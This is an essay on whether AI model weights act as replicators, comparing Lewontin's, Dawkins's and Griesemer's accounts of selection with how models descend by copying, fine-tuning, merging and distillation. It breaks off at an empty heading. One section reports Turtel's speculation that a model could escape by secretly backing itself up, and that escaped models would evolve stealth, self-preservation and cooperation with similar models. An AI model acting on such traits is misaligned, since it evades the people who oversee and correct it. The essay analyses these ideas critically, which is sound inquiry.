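# Do AI model weights need to be replicators? Replicator-free accounts of evolution and the selection of AI systems

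## Natural selection, replicators and the parts of an AI system

A population evolves by natural selection when its make-up changes because its members differ from one another, leave different numbers of offspring, and pass on some of their differences. Charles Darwin described this process in plants and animals. Biologists and philosophers have since restated it in terms general enough to cover molecules, groups and human customs. Some writers now extend it to artificial intelligence, where developers build new models out of old ones, keep some and abandon others. One version of this idea treats a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves, as central. Computers copy weights much as cells copy genes, and on this view the traits that spread among AI systems are the ones that lead to more copies of the weights behind them. The view's main concept, the replicator, comes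 from the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, but an older way of describing natural selection does not use it.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The most cited short statement of natural selection is in the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). It reduces Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behavior; the different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations. While all three hold, the population will evolve.

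The third principle requires only a correlation, in which the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too. Lewontin named no mechanism for it, and wrote that the population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of Mendelian genes, material in the cell outside the nucleus, or culture. He concluded that any entities in nature with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and he considered candidates from molecules to whole ecological communities. In his simplest example, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had put a single strand of RNA into a test tube with RNA building blocks and a copying enzyme. The strands multiplied, and copying mistakes produced mutants. When the mixture contained a chemical that hindered copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical both doubled every minute, so the mutant's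 advantage depended entirely on its surroundings.

Biologists often measure heredity by plotting offspring's trait values against their parents' and taking the slope of the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) defines heritability in the abstract as this slope. If the slope for height is zero, knowing the parents' height doesn't help predict the child's. If it is one half, parents two centimeters above the average have children who are, on average, one centimeter above it.

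Lewontin's wording needs one correction, which the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith made in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). Reproductive success itself need not be heritable, as long as some trait connected with it is. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects anyone's success. Godfrey-Smith also argued that, given the other conditions, heredity requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

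Three more of his points bear on AI, although he was not writing about it. He saw no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection, so it does not matter that people choose which models to keep. He also did not require variation to be random. It can even be directed at improvement, as it is when developers modify a model, though selection may then explain less of the result. Finally, he thought that culling alone is not selection in the full sense. If a disease kills more of one type than another, the mix of types changes, but the survivors still have to reproduce. By that standard, a company that retires a weak model has only culled, and full selection also requires the models it keeps to have descendants.

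### Replicators and interactors

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which is broad enough to include a page on a photocopier. The replicators that interested him had three further properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as longevity (they last a long time), fecundity (they produce many copies) and copy-fidelity (the copies are accurate). Longevity here refers to the pattern rather than the physical object. When a cell copies a DNA molecule, each new molecule contains only half of the original's material, but the sequence persists.

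In Dawkins's view, whole animals fail this test because sexual reproduction breaks up each animal's combination of genes after a single lifetime. Short stretches of DNA survive intact, so he treated genes as the units that selection preserves and bodies as "vehicles" that house the genes and help them multiply.

The philosopher David Hull thought that "vehicle" made the organism sound too passive, and proposed "interactor" instead. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) quotes the definitions Hull settled on in 1988. A replicator is "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". An interactor is something that interacts with its environment "as a cohesive whole" in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. Hull argued that people who debated "the unit of selection" had often been asking about two different roles,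 which the same thing can fill but doesn't have to.

In peppered moths, the interactor and the replicators are different things. Dark moths became more common relative to pale ones as industry changed their surroundings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) treats this as a clear case of evolution by natural selection. The interactor is the whole moth, because a hunting bird sees or misses the whole insect, not its genes. The replicators are the genes that make wings dark or pale, and they become more or less common because of what happens to the moths that carry them.

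Dawkins and Hull disagreed about whether an organism that reproduces without sex is a replicator. Hull was willing to call it one because it passes on nearly all of its structure, while Dawkins allowed only its genome. The same question arises for software. A technician can copy a weight file alone or together with the program and settings that run it, and Hull's definition does not obviously favor the weight file alone. Neither Dawkins nor Hull said much about what copying is, and Godfrey-Smith later tried to fill that gap with his own definition.

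### Weight files, checkpoints, deployments and instances

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights or parameters, until its predictions are good. A computer stores these numbers in a *weight file*. One of the toy models in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) has 1,185,409 weights, and commercial models have many billions.

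Developers commonly freeze a model's weights once training ends. What a user tells a frozen model can affect its later replies in that conversation, but it does not change the weights. Dalla Riva's analysis in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the weights being frozen, and no longer applies once they adapt to each task. He shows that learning from a prompt does not enlarge the set of situations a frozen model can tell apart. In biological terms, a conversation affects the organism but not what it can pass on, unless somebody saves the text and trains on it.

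A *checkpoint* is one saved version of a model's weights, counted as a member of a population of model versions. It contains the same numbers as a weight file, but identical files count as one checkpoint. A company with ten thousand identical copies of a file on its servers therefore has one checkpoint. If it trains the model for another week and saves the result, it has two. The claim that a model is "spreading" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the number of files has grown or the number of distinct versions descended from the model.

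A *deployment* is a checkpoint put into service, together with the software and hardware that run it. The software includes the standing instructions a company places before the user's text, the filters on inputs and outputs, and any tools the model can use. These additions can change behavior a great deal. In Hintze's study, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the self-replicating programs while he was using it as a coding agent. When he asked the same model for such a program through its provider's programming interface, a content filter blocked the request, so knowing only the weights would not have been enough to predict both outcomes.

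An *instance* is one running copy of a deployed model. A popular deployment may have thousands at once, and operators start and stop them as demand changes. Starting an instance loads another copy of the weights into a machine's memory, but it adds no new version to the population.

### How one model descends from another

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports that the repository Hugging Face had passed three million models by 2026, and that most models in public repositories derive from a few foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that other developers build on. A new model can descend from an old one in four ways.

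The simplest method is exact file copying, in which a person, or an AI agent with access to the file system, duplicates the weight file and runs the duplicate. This takes little effort and introduces no errors. Hintze concludes that a model that reproduces only in this way cannot evolve, because selection has no variation to work on. That is right for a lineage that begins with one file, but too strong for a mixed population. If two different checkpoints are in circulation and people copy one of them twice as often, the mix changes even though every copy is perfect. Lewontin described a similar change in two strains of bacteria growing in surplus broth, where one divides faster than the other. Exact copying can therefore change how common existing variants are, but it cannot produce new ones.

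Fine-tuning is one way to produce a child model from a parent. A developer copies the parent's weights and then trains the copy further on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as medical records or examples of polite refusals. The child starts out identical to its parent and diverges as training adjusts its weights. Hintze describes, but did not test, a self-reproducing form in which each model inherits its parent's weights and a collection of training text, and changes to the text introduce variation.

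Merging gives a model two or more parents. In the basic method, the developer lines up the parents' weights and averages them number by number, which requires networks of the same shape. Gilestro calls merging mainstream practice, with thousands of hybrid checkpoints, some of them at the top of performance rankings. In his experiments, language models merged from specialists outperformed all of their parents, but parents that had learned conflicting conventions could not be merged. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.4 in the merged model, a value that neither parent had. Genes do not mix in this way, because a child receives a particular version of a gene from its mother or its father, never the average of the two.

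The last way is distillation, or more loosely, retraining on an old model's outputs. The old model answers many questions or writes a large body of text, and a developer trains a new model to produce similar text. The new model can have a different size and design, and its weights can start from random values. The old model's text is used in training, but its weights are not, so the training process must find a new set of weights that produces similar behavior.

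Much of AI training now works this way at least in part. Gilestro cites documented cases in which models wrote over 98 percent of the data that leading developers use to align their models, or make them behave as intended. Models do inherit skills this way, but some are lost. In Gilestro's simplest simulation, a child learns from a finite sample of its parent's output, so it doesn't learn a rare skill that is missing from the sample. Over many generations, the rare skills tend to vanish first. Hintze tried teaching with a small pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B. The child reproduced almost exactly the "genome", a short program it was meant to pass on, but it acquired only part of what its parent knew, and this took billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and days of computing.

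Developers also combine these methods, which gives a model more than one parent. For example, they can copy the weights of model A and fine-tune the copy on text generated by model B. The new model's weights descend from A, but its tone or its habit of refusing certain requests may come from B.

Most biological vocabulary for AI does not specify which of these lines of descent counts. A table in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) matches heritable characteristics with "inherited model or agent configurations", offspring with modified models or agents, and differences in reproductive success with the evaluation and retention of candidates. An agent's configuration can include instructions and tools that are not part of the weights. Dalla Riva likewise applies selection to lineages of models, provided that heredity, variation and selection are present.

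### The question

Computers copy weights, usually exactly, so a weight file is already a replicator by Dawkins's broad definition. The dispute is over whether that label helps explain which AI traits spread, beyond what can be explained without it. Suppose that a habit of flattering users becomes more common among AI models over several years. On the *weight-centered view*, weights or patterns within them are replicators, and the habit spread because it caused the weights that produce it to be copied. A *population-level account* would explain the spread without the term. It would hold that checkpoints or deployments differed in how much they flattered, that developers kept and built on the more flattering ones, and that the descendants resembled their predecessors, whether through copied weights, training text or anything else.

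## The case for treating weights as replicators

The weight-centered view extends an argument that Dawkins first made about genes to AI. In *The New Replicators*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins argued that genes are special because they are replicators. He thought Darwinism was too big a theory to restrict to genes, and he proposed that units of culture, which he named memes, evolve because people copy them from one another. By the same reasoning, natural selection could act on weights if they last and multiply as genes do.

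### Why genes last and organisms do not

Natural selection usually takes many generations to change a population much. Dawkins argued that whatever it acts on must last that long, which rules out an animal and its particular combination of genes. Suppose an animal has single copies of ten useful gene versions, each on a different chromosome. A child has a one in two chance of inheriting any one of them, but a 1 in 1,024 chance of inheriting all ten. The combination almost always breaks up after one generation, while each gene version can persist for thousands.

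Genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, but not indefinitely. When the body makes eggs or sperm, matching chromosomes exchange segments, and this is more likely to split a long stretch of DNA than a short one. Dawkins therefore set no fixed length for a gene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted as a gene any portion of a chromosome that could last enough generations for selection to act on it. He also accepted that if chromosomes did not exchange segments, a whole chromosome would be a replicator.

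His second reason for excluding organisms was that they cannot pass on changes to their own structure. A dog that loses a leg still has four-legged puppies, but a mutation in one of its genes appears in later copies of that gene. Biologists have since found some exceptions, in which changes outside the DNA sequence reach the next generation.

### How weight files compare with genes

Dawkins's three properties of replicators, longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity, apply easily to AI model weights. A weight file is a list of numbers that does not depend on any particular disk. A company can move it to new hardware whenever the old hardware wears out, and the numbers will be the same after twenty years. An instance may run for only a few minutes, and it leaves no offspring, because the next instance starts from the stored file. Dawkins described the selfish gene as "all replicas of a particular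 bit of DNA, distributed throughout the world". A set of weights likewise persists as the numbers that all its copies share.

Copying weights is also fast. The smallest model that wrote a self-replicating program in Hintze's experiments had 27 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it fills 54 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit network connection can transfer in about 45 seconds.

The clearest advantage weights have over memes is that they can be copied more accurately. Dawkins admitted that he was on shaky ground in calling memes replicators, because people often change ideas as they pass them on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers have largely abandoned the memetic approach to culture. Weights avoid this copying problem because a computer can check a copied file against the original and repeat the transfer if a single digit is wrong.

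Weights also pass Dawkins's second test, because if a developer fine-tunes a weight file, later copies contain the changes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* calls it Lamarckian when later models inherit learned improvements, after the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Training changes the weights that computers copy, whereas an animal's learning doesn't change its genes, so learning and mutation are harder to tell apart in models than in biology.

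Dawkins also defined a narrower category, active germ-line replicators, for the replicators that matter most to evolution. An active replicator influences its own chances of being copied, and a germ-line replicator can have an unlimited line of descendants. Weights appear to meet both conditions. They determine much of a model's behavior, which affects whether developers copy the model or drop it. A file of random numbers is just as easy to copy, but its contents give nobody a reason to copy it. The Diff, a finance newsletter, similarly compares fixed weights to DNA, a baseline code whose effects vary with context.

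There is also a practical reason to focus on the weights rather than the instances. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models how human and AI populations affect each other's growth, points out that instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a fault in either can affect them all at once. If the same flaw makes ten thousand instances mishandle the same request, an observer who treats them as independent individuals will badly misjudge the risk.

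### Three claims about weights

All of this could be true even if replicators don't explain which AI traits spread. The weight-centered view combines three claims, each stronger than the last.

The *copying claim*, that computers copy weights and the copies keep their structure, is plainly true. The comparison with genes adds only that weights can influence how often people copy them.

The *necessity claim* is that natural selection among AI systems requires replicators, and that weights fill this role. Dawkins accepted a general version of the first part, that evolution by natural selection cannot occur without replicators. The claim could be false because selection may not need replicators, or because the replicators may be something other than weights, such as training text or program code.

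The *benefit claim* is that AI traits exist because they help the weights get copied. It follows Dawkins's view that adaptations are always for the good of replicators. He wrote that he had coined "vehicle" "not to praise it but to bury it", because he thought a clear account of selection could leave organisms out.

Flattery shows how the three claims differ. The copying claim is only that developers copied the weights of flattering models. The necessity claim is that selection could not have spread flattery unless weights, as replicators, had passed it on. The benefit claim is that flattery exists to get weights copied, whatever it does for users, the company or the running system. The benefit claim matters in practice only when what gets weights copied differs from what benefits the others, as it would if a deployed assistant helped to install its own replacement because the replacement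 contained its weights. Someone could accept the necessity claim and still reject the benefit claim.

### From whole models to patterns of weights

Ben Turtel argues in *Darwin's LLMs* that natural selection is already shaping AI, whatever developers and governments intend. He uses Dawkins's broad definition of a replicator to conclude that AI models either are replicators or contain them. He then applies Lewontin's three conditions to large language models. The models vary, because developers have derived many variants from base models. They show heredity, because an unmodified copy is identical to its parent and a modified one keeps most of its parent's traits unless fine-tuning overwrites them. They also differ in success, since the most popular models on Hugging Face have millions of downloads and the least popular have none.

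Turtel calls Lewontin's conditions necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. If they are sufficient, his case that AI models evolve is already complete without the concept of a replicator. Replicators become important only when he answers an objection.

AI models can evolve even though they depend on people and hardware to reproduce. Turtel answers the objection that they can't by arguing that replicators don't need to build their own vehicles. He points out that viruses cannot reproduce without infecting a host, yet they evolve faster than most cellular life. Ordinary genes also support his point, since DNA cannot copy itself without the machinery of a cell. Hintze also compares his self-replicating programs to viruses, because their computing environment runs, trains and samples the models much as a host cell supplies its machinery.

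Weights may not evolve as viruses do, because developers pick models for what the models can do, while cells don't select viruses for their usefulness. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. A virus is a good comparison for the ecosystem scenario, but the breeder scenario seems closer to the facts for the near future. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also assumes that, at least at first, people will decide which systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow.

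Turtel's view is distinctive because he compares the whole model to an organism, which is only a vehicle for its genes, the replicators. In AI, he writes, "the replicator isn't the whole model" but the "specific traits and patterns of weights" that make people or machines more likely to copy the model. Traits and patterns of weights are different things, however. A tendency to flatter is an effect of weights, as a moth's dark wings are an effect of its genes. In Dawkins's scheme, only the patterns could be replicators, and the traits would be the means by which the patterns spread.

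Dawkins looked below the level of the organism because sex breaks up combinations of genes. This reason only partly applies to AI models. Most models that descend by file copying or fine-tuning have a single parent, and Dawkins was willing to treat the entire genome of a single-parent organism as one replicator. By that standard, the replicator in exact copying is the whole weight file. Merging is more like sex, although it blends the parents' weights, whereas genes from two parents remain separate.

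Fine-tuning gives Turtel a better argument. It can shift many of the numbers slightly, so the exact file doesn't survive even when the behavior does. If anything in the weights lasts through ten rounds of fine-tuning, it must be more abstract than the list of numbers. Such a thing could fit the definition of a gene given by George Williams, the biologist whose work inspired Dawkins. He counted as a gene any hereditary information on which selection acts several times faster than the information itself changes. Suppose that models with a certain pattern leave 10 percent more descendants than models without it, and that fine-tuning destroys the pattern in one child model out of a hundred. The pattern would qualify, but it wouldn't if fine-tuning destroyed it in one child out of five. To apply this test, a researcher would need a way to recognize the same pattern in parent and child, and Turtel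 doesn't supply one. It is also an open question whether selection on parts of a model explains anything that selection on whole models doesn't.

### The traits Turtel predicts

Turtel's predictions concern models that have escaped human control. He borrows the escape hypothesis about viruses, which holds that they began as genetic elements inside cells and acquired mutations that let them move between cells. An AI model might escape in a similar way if one of the millions of experiments and fine-tunes under way happened to produce a model that secretly backed itself up. Such a mutation could be as rare as one in a million, since it has to succeed only once. He adds that a model, unlike a virus, could also recognize and exploit an opportunity to escape.

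Among escaped models he expects selection to favor five traits:

- stealth, including slow replication and modest use of computing resources;
- self-preservation;
- recognition of similar models and cooperation with them;
- self-modification, in which a model fine-tunes itself or produces slightly different variants;
- intelligence, which would help a model to survive, replicate and avoid countermeasures.

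None of these requires a model to want copies of itself. Turtel argues that a trait that leads to more copies will tend to become more common, whatever the model wants.

For most of the list, that reasoning works just as well with whole models as with patterns of weights. A model that hides successfully will outlast one that does not, and explaining this doesn't require identifying a replicator. Cooperation among similar models is different. Biologists explain why animals make sacrifices for relatives by the genes they share, and Turtel applies the same explanation to AI. Here the benefit claim would help explain the behavior, because a model that sacrificed itself for others with the same weights would gain nothing as an individual.

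Hintze's experiments raise a doubt about self-modification. When his programs copied their own weights with random mutations, the mutations broke the programs. Populations either deteriorated until they collapsed or switched off their mutation and stopped changing. Selection favored accurate copying over trying changes. The result does not rule out Turtel's prediction, because changes made by fine-tuning are directed at a goal, unlike random mutations.

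Turtel also suggests that traits could spread through a population without reproduction, and much faster than through it. He cites research by Anthropic on "subliminal learning", in which a model with a preference for owls passed it on to another model through training data consisting only of numbers. Such a trait would spread through training data rather than the copying of a weight file, which is hard to reconcile with an account that treats patterns of weights as the replicators.

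### An evolutionary argument without replicators

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks had already argued that natural selection would shape AI, and his main argument does not rely on replicators. Its two premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition pushes companies and armed forces to adopt whichever systems work best. For the second premise he uses Lewontin's conditions, but he restates heredity as "retention", which requires that later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.

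Retention is a much weaker requirement than copying. According to Hendrycks, a new model meets it by imitating an old one or by learning from data that the old one produced. Even a model trained from scratch can meet it, because developers reuse successful designs, datasets and training environments. He cites Godfrey-Smith's *The Replicator in Retrospect* for the point that the standard equation for evolutionary change requires similarity between generations, but not copying. His argument therefore does not depend on the claim that replicators are necessary.

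His first premise is closer to Dawkins. Hendrycks defines selfish behavior as behavior that spreads an agent's information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but he also calls it a selfish carrier of information, because the queen and the other workers share much of its information. This is the gene's point of view with "information" substituted for genes. The information could equally be in weights, a dataset or a design. Hendrycks's argument depends on selection favoring whatever spreads information, a claim that is related to the benefit claim but gives weights no special place.

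Later writers have used the argument in the same way. Armstrong applies Hendrycks's version of the conditions to models that hobbyists fine-tune and merge. Fine-tuning supplies the variation, merging passes traits on, and people's preferences determine which models have descendants. Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can undergo Darwinian evolution, which covers much more than weights. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* represents evolution as a directed walk through a tree of possible programs, in which earlier systems help to design later ones. A system that designed its successor from scratch could shape the successor's behavior without passing on any weights.

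### What selection acts on in machine learning

A writer can also focus on parameters without accepting Turtel's conclusions. In *The Resource Frame* (renamed and substantially revised in January 2026), Eric Drexler writes that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". An architecture is a network's overall design, as distinct from the numbers in it. Turtel and Drexler both count parameters, but not the running system, among the things that selection acts on.

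Drexler and Turtel disagree about what selection rewards. Drexler thinks it rewards fitness for purpose. Training keeps parameters that reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly a model performs on its training task. Researchers keep architectures that learn efficiently and procedures that reliably produce useful systems. None of these criteria include a model's own persistence, so he expects no basic drive for survival to emerge by default. He compares AI development to the breeding of dogs and cattle, which made animals more useful and pleasing to people and often less able to live in the wild. He worries most that AI systems will become very good at giving people what they appear to want, with disastrous results. Flattery would fit that prediction at least as well as it fits Turtel's.

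Drexler's list combines two processes that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats separately. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a computer repeatedly calculates how to change each weight to reduce the loss and makes a small change. One set of weights changes gradually, without rivals or offspring, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* likens this to the development of a single organism. The counterpart of natural selection comes after training, when developers, consumers and regulators influence which models people use, copy or ban. Drexler is right that training does not reward a model for getting its weights copied, but that does not settle what happens among finished models, where some weights end up with more copies than others.

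He also describes how useful features can spread without anyone copying weights. When one team publishes a better architecture, other teams can adopt it at once and combine it with their own work. Birds and bats could not borrow from each other this way, so each lineage had to evolve its own wings. If we tracked only copied weights, we would miss the connection between two models that share a design but were trained separately.

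Drexler relies only on the copying claim, and he draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Turtel. Animals had to survive to reproduce, because DNA passes from molecule to molecule in an unbroken chain. Developers can start a model on demand from a stored file, so an instance that does nothing to protect itself can have as many successors as one that does. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes Drexler's sentence about selection to support the similar point that a deployed model has no stake in its future copies. The permanence that makes weights resemble genes removes one of the main evolutionary reasons for a running model to preserve itself. But this holds only as long as somebody keeps the file, and Turtel's predictions are about escaped models that would have to keep it themselves.

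## Griesemer's reproducers: material overlap and development

In *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance* (2000), the philosopher of biology James Griesemer rejected the idea that copying is the basic event in evolution. The weight-centered view starts from that idea and adds that weights copy well. Griesemer thought that living things, unlike a machine copying a page, make offspring partly out of their own bodies, and that the offspring then change until they can do the same. He called anything that does this a reproducer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reproducer as a generalization of the replicator, and traces it partly to work on the origin of life, where nobody can assume that accurate copying already exists.

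### What a reproducer is

Griesemer's first condition is material overlap, which means that some parts of the offspring were once parts of the parent. "In biology you follow the stuff," he wrote. When a bacterium divides, everything in the two new cells at the start came from the old one. An animal begins as an egg and a sperm that were parts of its parents. Copying passes on a structure but need not pass on any matter. Griesemer compared a photocopy of a painting with half of the torn canvas. Both resemble the original, but only the half-canvas is made of material from it.

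Reproduction requires more than material overlap. Cutting a loaf in half produces two pieces made entirely of the old loaf, but the loaf has not reproduced. The parts that pass to the offspring must also enable it to develop. Griesemer wanted the weakest idea of development that evolutionary theory needs, so he defined it as acquiring the capacity to reproduce. Reproduction therefore means making things that can acquire that capacity. A newborn mouse, for example, cannot yet have young, and a newly divided cell must grow and duplicate its chromosomes before it can divide again.

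This definition refers to itself, so it needs a base case. A mouse develops because its cells reproduce, and each of those cells has to develop before it can reproduce. Griesemer's base case was things that can reproduce from the moment they exist, a condition he called null development. His candidate was a cycle of chemical reactions in which any one of the chemicals can regenerate the whole cycle without first changing.

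Offspring do not have to look like their parents to meet either condition. Wingless parents can have winged young. Evolution by natural selection also needs heritable variation, but Griesemer treated resemblance as a matter of degree, and thought that selection could improve it. He then defined two narrower processes:

- inheritance, which is reproduction in which the mechanisms of development that pass to the offspring have themselves evolved;
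- replication, which is inheritance in which those mechanisms use a code, as cells do with DNA.

On this scheme a gene does not replicate by itself. It is one piece of the cellular machinery that does.

### What talk of copying leaves out

Griesemer argued that when no matter passes from an original to its copy, the surroundings must carry the whole structure for a time, so they have to be more complex than the original. A photocopier, for example, holds the entire pattern of a page as electric charge on its drum and rebuilds it on a fresh sheet, and it needs repair staff and suppliers to keep running. A parent that packs working machinery into an egg depends much less on its surroundings. Griesemer thought Dawkins had underestimated this difference when he praised both DNA and digital computers. Cells can pass on DNA reliably in fairly simple conditions because each new cell also receives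 the copying machinery.

Griesemer also thought that the replicator picture separates heredity from development. The nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann held that a continuous line of germ cells connects the generations, while bodies are side branches that die. Later biologists replaced the germ cells in his picture with DNA and the body with proteins. In their version, genes pass down the generations and also build each organism, so replication seems able to continue without bodies. In *The Material Basis of Evolutionary Theory*, Griesemer described this as a change from a doctrine about a material process to a dogma about the flow of genetic information, and he wanted a theory that followed biological matter instead.

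Griesemer criticized the replicator concept directly in *The Informational Gene and the Substantial Body* (2005), and *Thermodynamics, and the origin of replicators* (2010) quotes the central passage. He argued that whether a parent's DNA sequence reappears in its offspring affects how closely the two resemble each other, but not what reproduction is. In his view, DNA replication is one of several mechanisms that could have filled the same role. He concluded, "It is not necessary that reproducers be replicators in Dawkins's sense."

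The argument is strongest for the earliest life. To copy a long genome accurately, a cell needs enzymes that correct mistakes, and it needs a long genome to make those enzymes. If evolution could begin only with accurate replicators, accurate replication could hardly have evolved. Reproducers avoid this problem because their offspring can resemble them poorly at first and more closely as evolution proceeds.

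### Life cycles as the thing that recurs

Griesemer was partly arguing with people who shared his doubts about genes. Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, two advocates of developmental systems theory, held that genes are only one of many resources an organism needs to develop, and that they have no special control over the others. They concluded that the replicator is the whole life cycle. In *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, Griffiths and Stotz emphasize that the basic unit is the cycle as a process, not the set of resources that goes into it.

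Griesemer objected that Griffiths and Gray had not explained what it means for a life cycle to replicate. If they meant only that features of one cycle reappear in the next, they had restated the fact that parents and offspring are correlated. He preferred to sort resources by how they come to be present in each generation. The sun persists, a turtle makes a new nest out of beach sand, and cells come from other cells. Of these, only cells reproduce. Griffiths and Gray had also concluded that nothing separates biological from cultural evolution, and Griesemer used material overlap to distinguish the two again.

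The life-cycle view seems at first to suit AI better than Griesemer's. A company collects text, trains a model, tests it, releases it, records how customers respond, and uses those records to train the next one. Weights are one part of this cycle, along with chips, engineers, code and data. A model trained from scratch belongs to the cycle just as much as a fine-tuned copy.

But a list of everything that recurs does not explain why one habit spreads and another dies out. Suppose two companies use the same chips and the same training method, but only one of them trains on customers' ratings. If its models flatter more, the difference is due to the ratings rather than the chips, even though both companies need chips to train. An advocate of life cycles still has to identify what varies between lineages, and an explanation that does this is very close to a population-level account.

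### Does a weight file reproduce?

Griesemer did not write about neural networks, but his conditions are easy to apply to them. When a technician copies a weight file from one drive to another, the first drive reads its stored charges and sends out signals, and the second sets charges in its own memory cells. No material that held the file on the first drive ends up in the second, so file copying fails the test of material overlap as clearly as photocopying does.

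Engineers could arrange for material overlap between copies of a model. Many servers keep the same data on a pair of mirrored drives in case one fails. A technician could separate the pair, put each drive in a new server with a blank one, and let each server copy the data onto the blank drive. Each new pair would contain half the matter of the old pair, much as each new DNA molecule contains one strand of the old one. The model would behave exactly as before, and developers would have no more reason to build on it. Material overlap therefore seems unlikely to help explain which AI traits spread.

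A copied file also fails the development condition, though less clearly. Other things can copy it, but it never has the capacity to reproduce. Because it arrives complete and a computer can copy it again at once, someone might call this null development, which Griesemer accepted at the bottom of his hierarchy. His chemical cycles, however, regenerate themselves, and a file on a drive does not.

Griesemer's account does not rule out evolution in AI models. He allowed that systems without reproducers could still evolve if they varied and differed in fitness, and he classed such cases as non-biological cultural evolution. He expected them to change in different ways from living things because signals and matter travel differently. He noted that even the internet has different dynamics from mailing floppy disks. His account therefore weakens the weight-centered view's analogy between weights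 and genes more than it limits what AI can do. If genes matter because they belong to machinery that passes physically from parent to offspring, more accurate copying does not make weights more like genes.

The photocopier argument is more useful for AI than the definition of a reproducer. No machinery travels with a weight file, so compatible software, enough memory and people who want to run the model must already be in place wherever the file is sent. Two equally capable checkpoints may spread very differently if one fits on an ordinary graphics card and the other needs a rack of specialized chips. How accurately computers copy the weights would not explain this difference.

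Perhaps the reproducer is something larger, such as an AI company with its staff, code and machines, but a company does not multiply when it trains a new model. Companies do occasionally reproduce in something like Griesemer's sense. When researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, part of the first organization became part of the second, and the new company had to raise money, hire staff and obtain computing power before it could have offshoots of its own. But such splits are rare, while developers release new models several times a year. The splits might explain why two companies share certain habits, but they could hardly explain how flattery spreads from one release to the next.

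Training might also count as development. A network begins with random weights and ends with abilities, which resembles growing up. But Griesemer's test is whether it acquires the capacity to reproduce, and a computer can copy an untrained network as easily as a trained one. Training does give a model the capacity to have descendants when its output helps to produce the next model, as in distillation, because an untrained network has no abilities to pass on, but there is still no material overlap between the models.

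### Retroviruses

The main objection to requiring material overlap is based on viruses. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, agreed that offspring usually contain matter from their parents, but denied that evolution requires it. His most important counterexample is retroviruses, such as HIV, which carry their genes as RNA. When a retrovirus infects a cell, it copies its sequence into the cell's DNA. The cell later uses that DNA to make the RNA and proteins for new virus particles. Apart from an occasional recycled molecule, nothing in the new particles was ever part of the old one. Yet retroviruses clearly evolve, and small variations pass reliably from one particle to the next.

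He called this formal reproduction, because the parent determines the offspring's form without giving it any matter. Another of his examples is the LINE transposon, a stretch of DNA that can multiply within a genome. A dividing cell copies the transposon along with the rest of its DNA, and this copying involves the usual material overlap. But the transposon can also cause the cell to make an RNA version of it, which proteins carry back to the nucleus and use to write the sequence into the DNA at another place. That new copy contains none of the old DNA. A mutation can be passed on by either route, so it would be strange to count only one as reproduction.

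Godfrey-Smith granted that reproduction without material overlap is unusual and depends on other things, such as cells, that reproduce in the ordinary way, but he did not think this made overlap a requirement of Darwinism. He also found the requirement of development too narrow. Saying that viruses develop stretches the word, and they would evolve whether or not it applied to them. *Thermodynamics, and the origin of replicators* sides with Griesemer against replicators but also gives up material overlap. Its example is clay crystals, in which each layer acts as a template for the next, although Griesemer had specifically ruled out crystal growth as a form of reproduction.

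Griesemer later responded to the challenge by arguing that HIV is a reproducer after all, with its surroundings supporting its development. One way to defend this is to treat infected cells, rather than virus particles, as the reproducers. An infected cell builds a virus particle out of its own materials, and the particle enters and infects a second cell. The second cell now contains some of the first cell's matter, so there is material overlap.

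This repair does not work well for AI. Suppose we count servers that run a model, rather than weight files. The first site gives matter to the second if a courier brings the weights on a drive that is installed in the second server, but not if the same weights arrive through a cable. The deliveries may differ in speed and cost, but the model at the second site is the same and has the same prospects either way.

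Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, examines several attempts to show that natural selection does not require reproduction. If any of them succeeds, neither of Griesemer's conditions is necessary for selection.

### Are weights reproducees?

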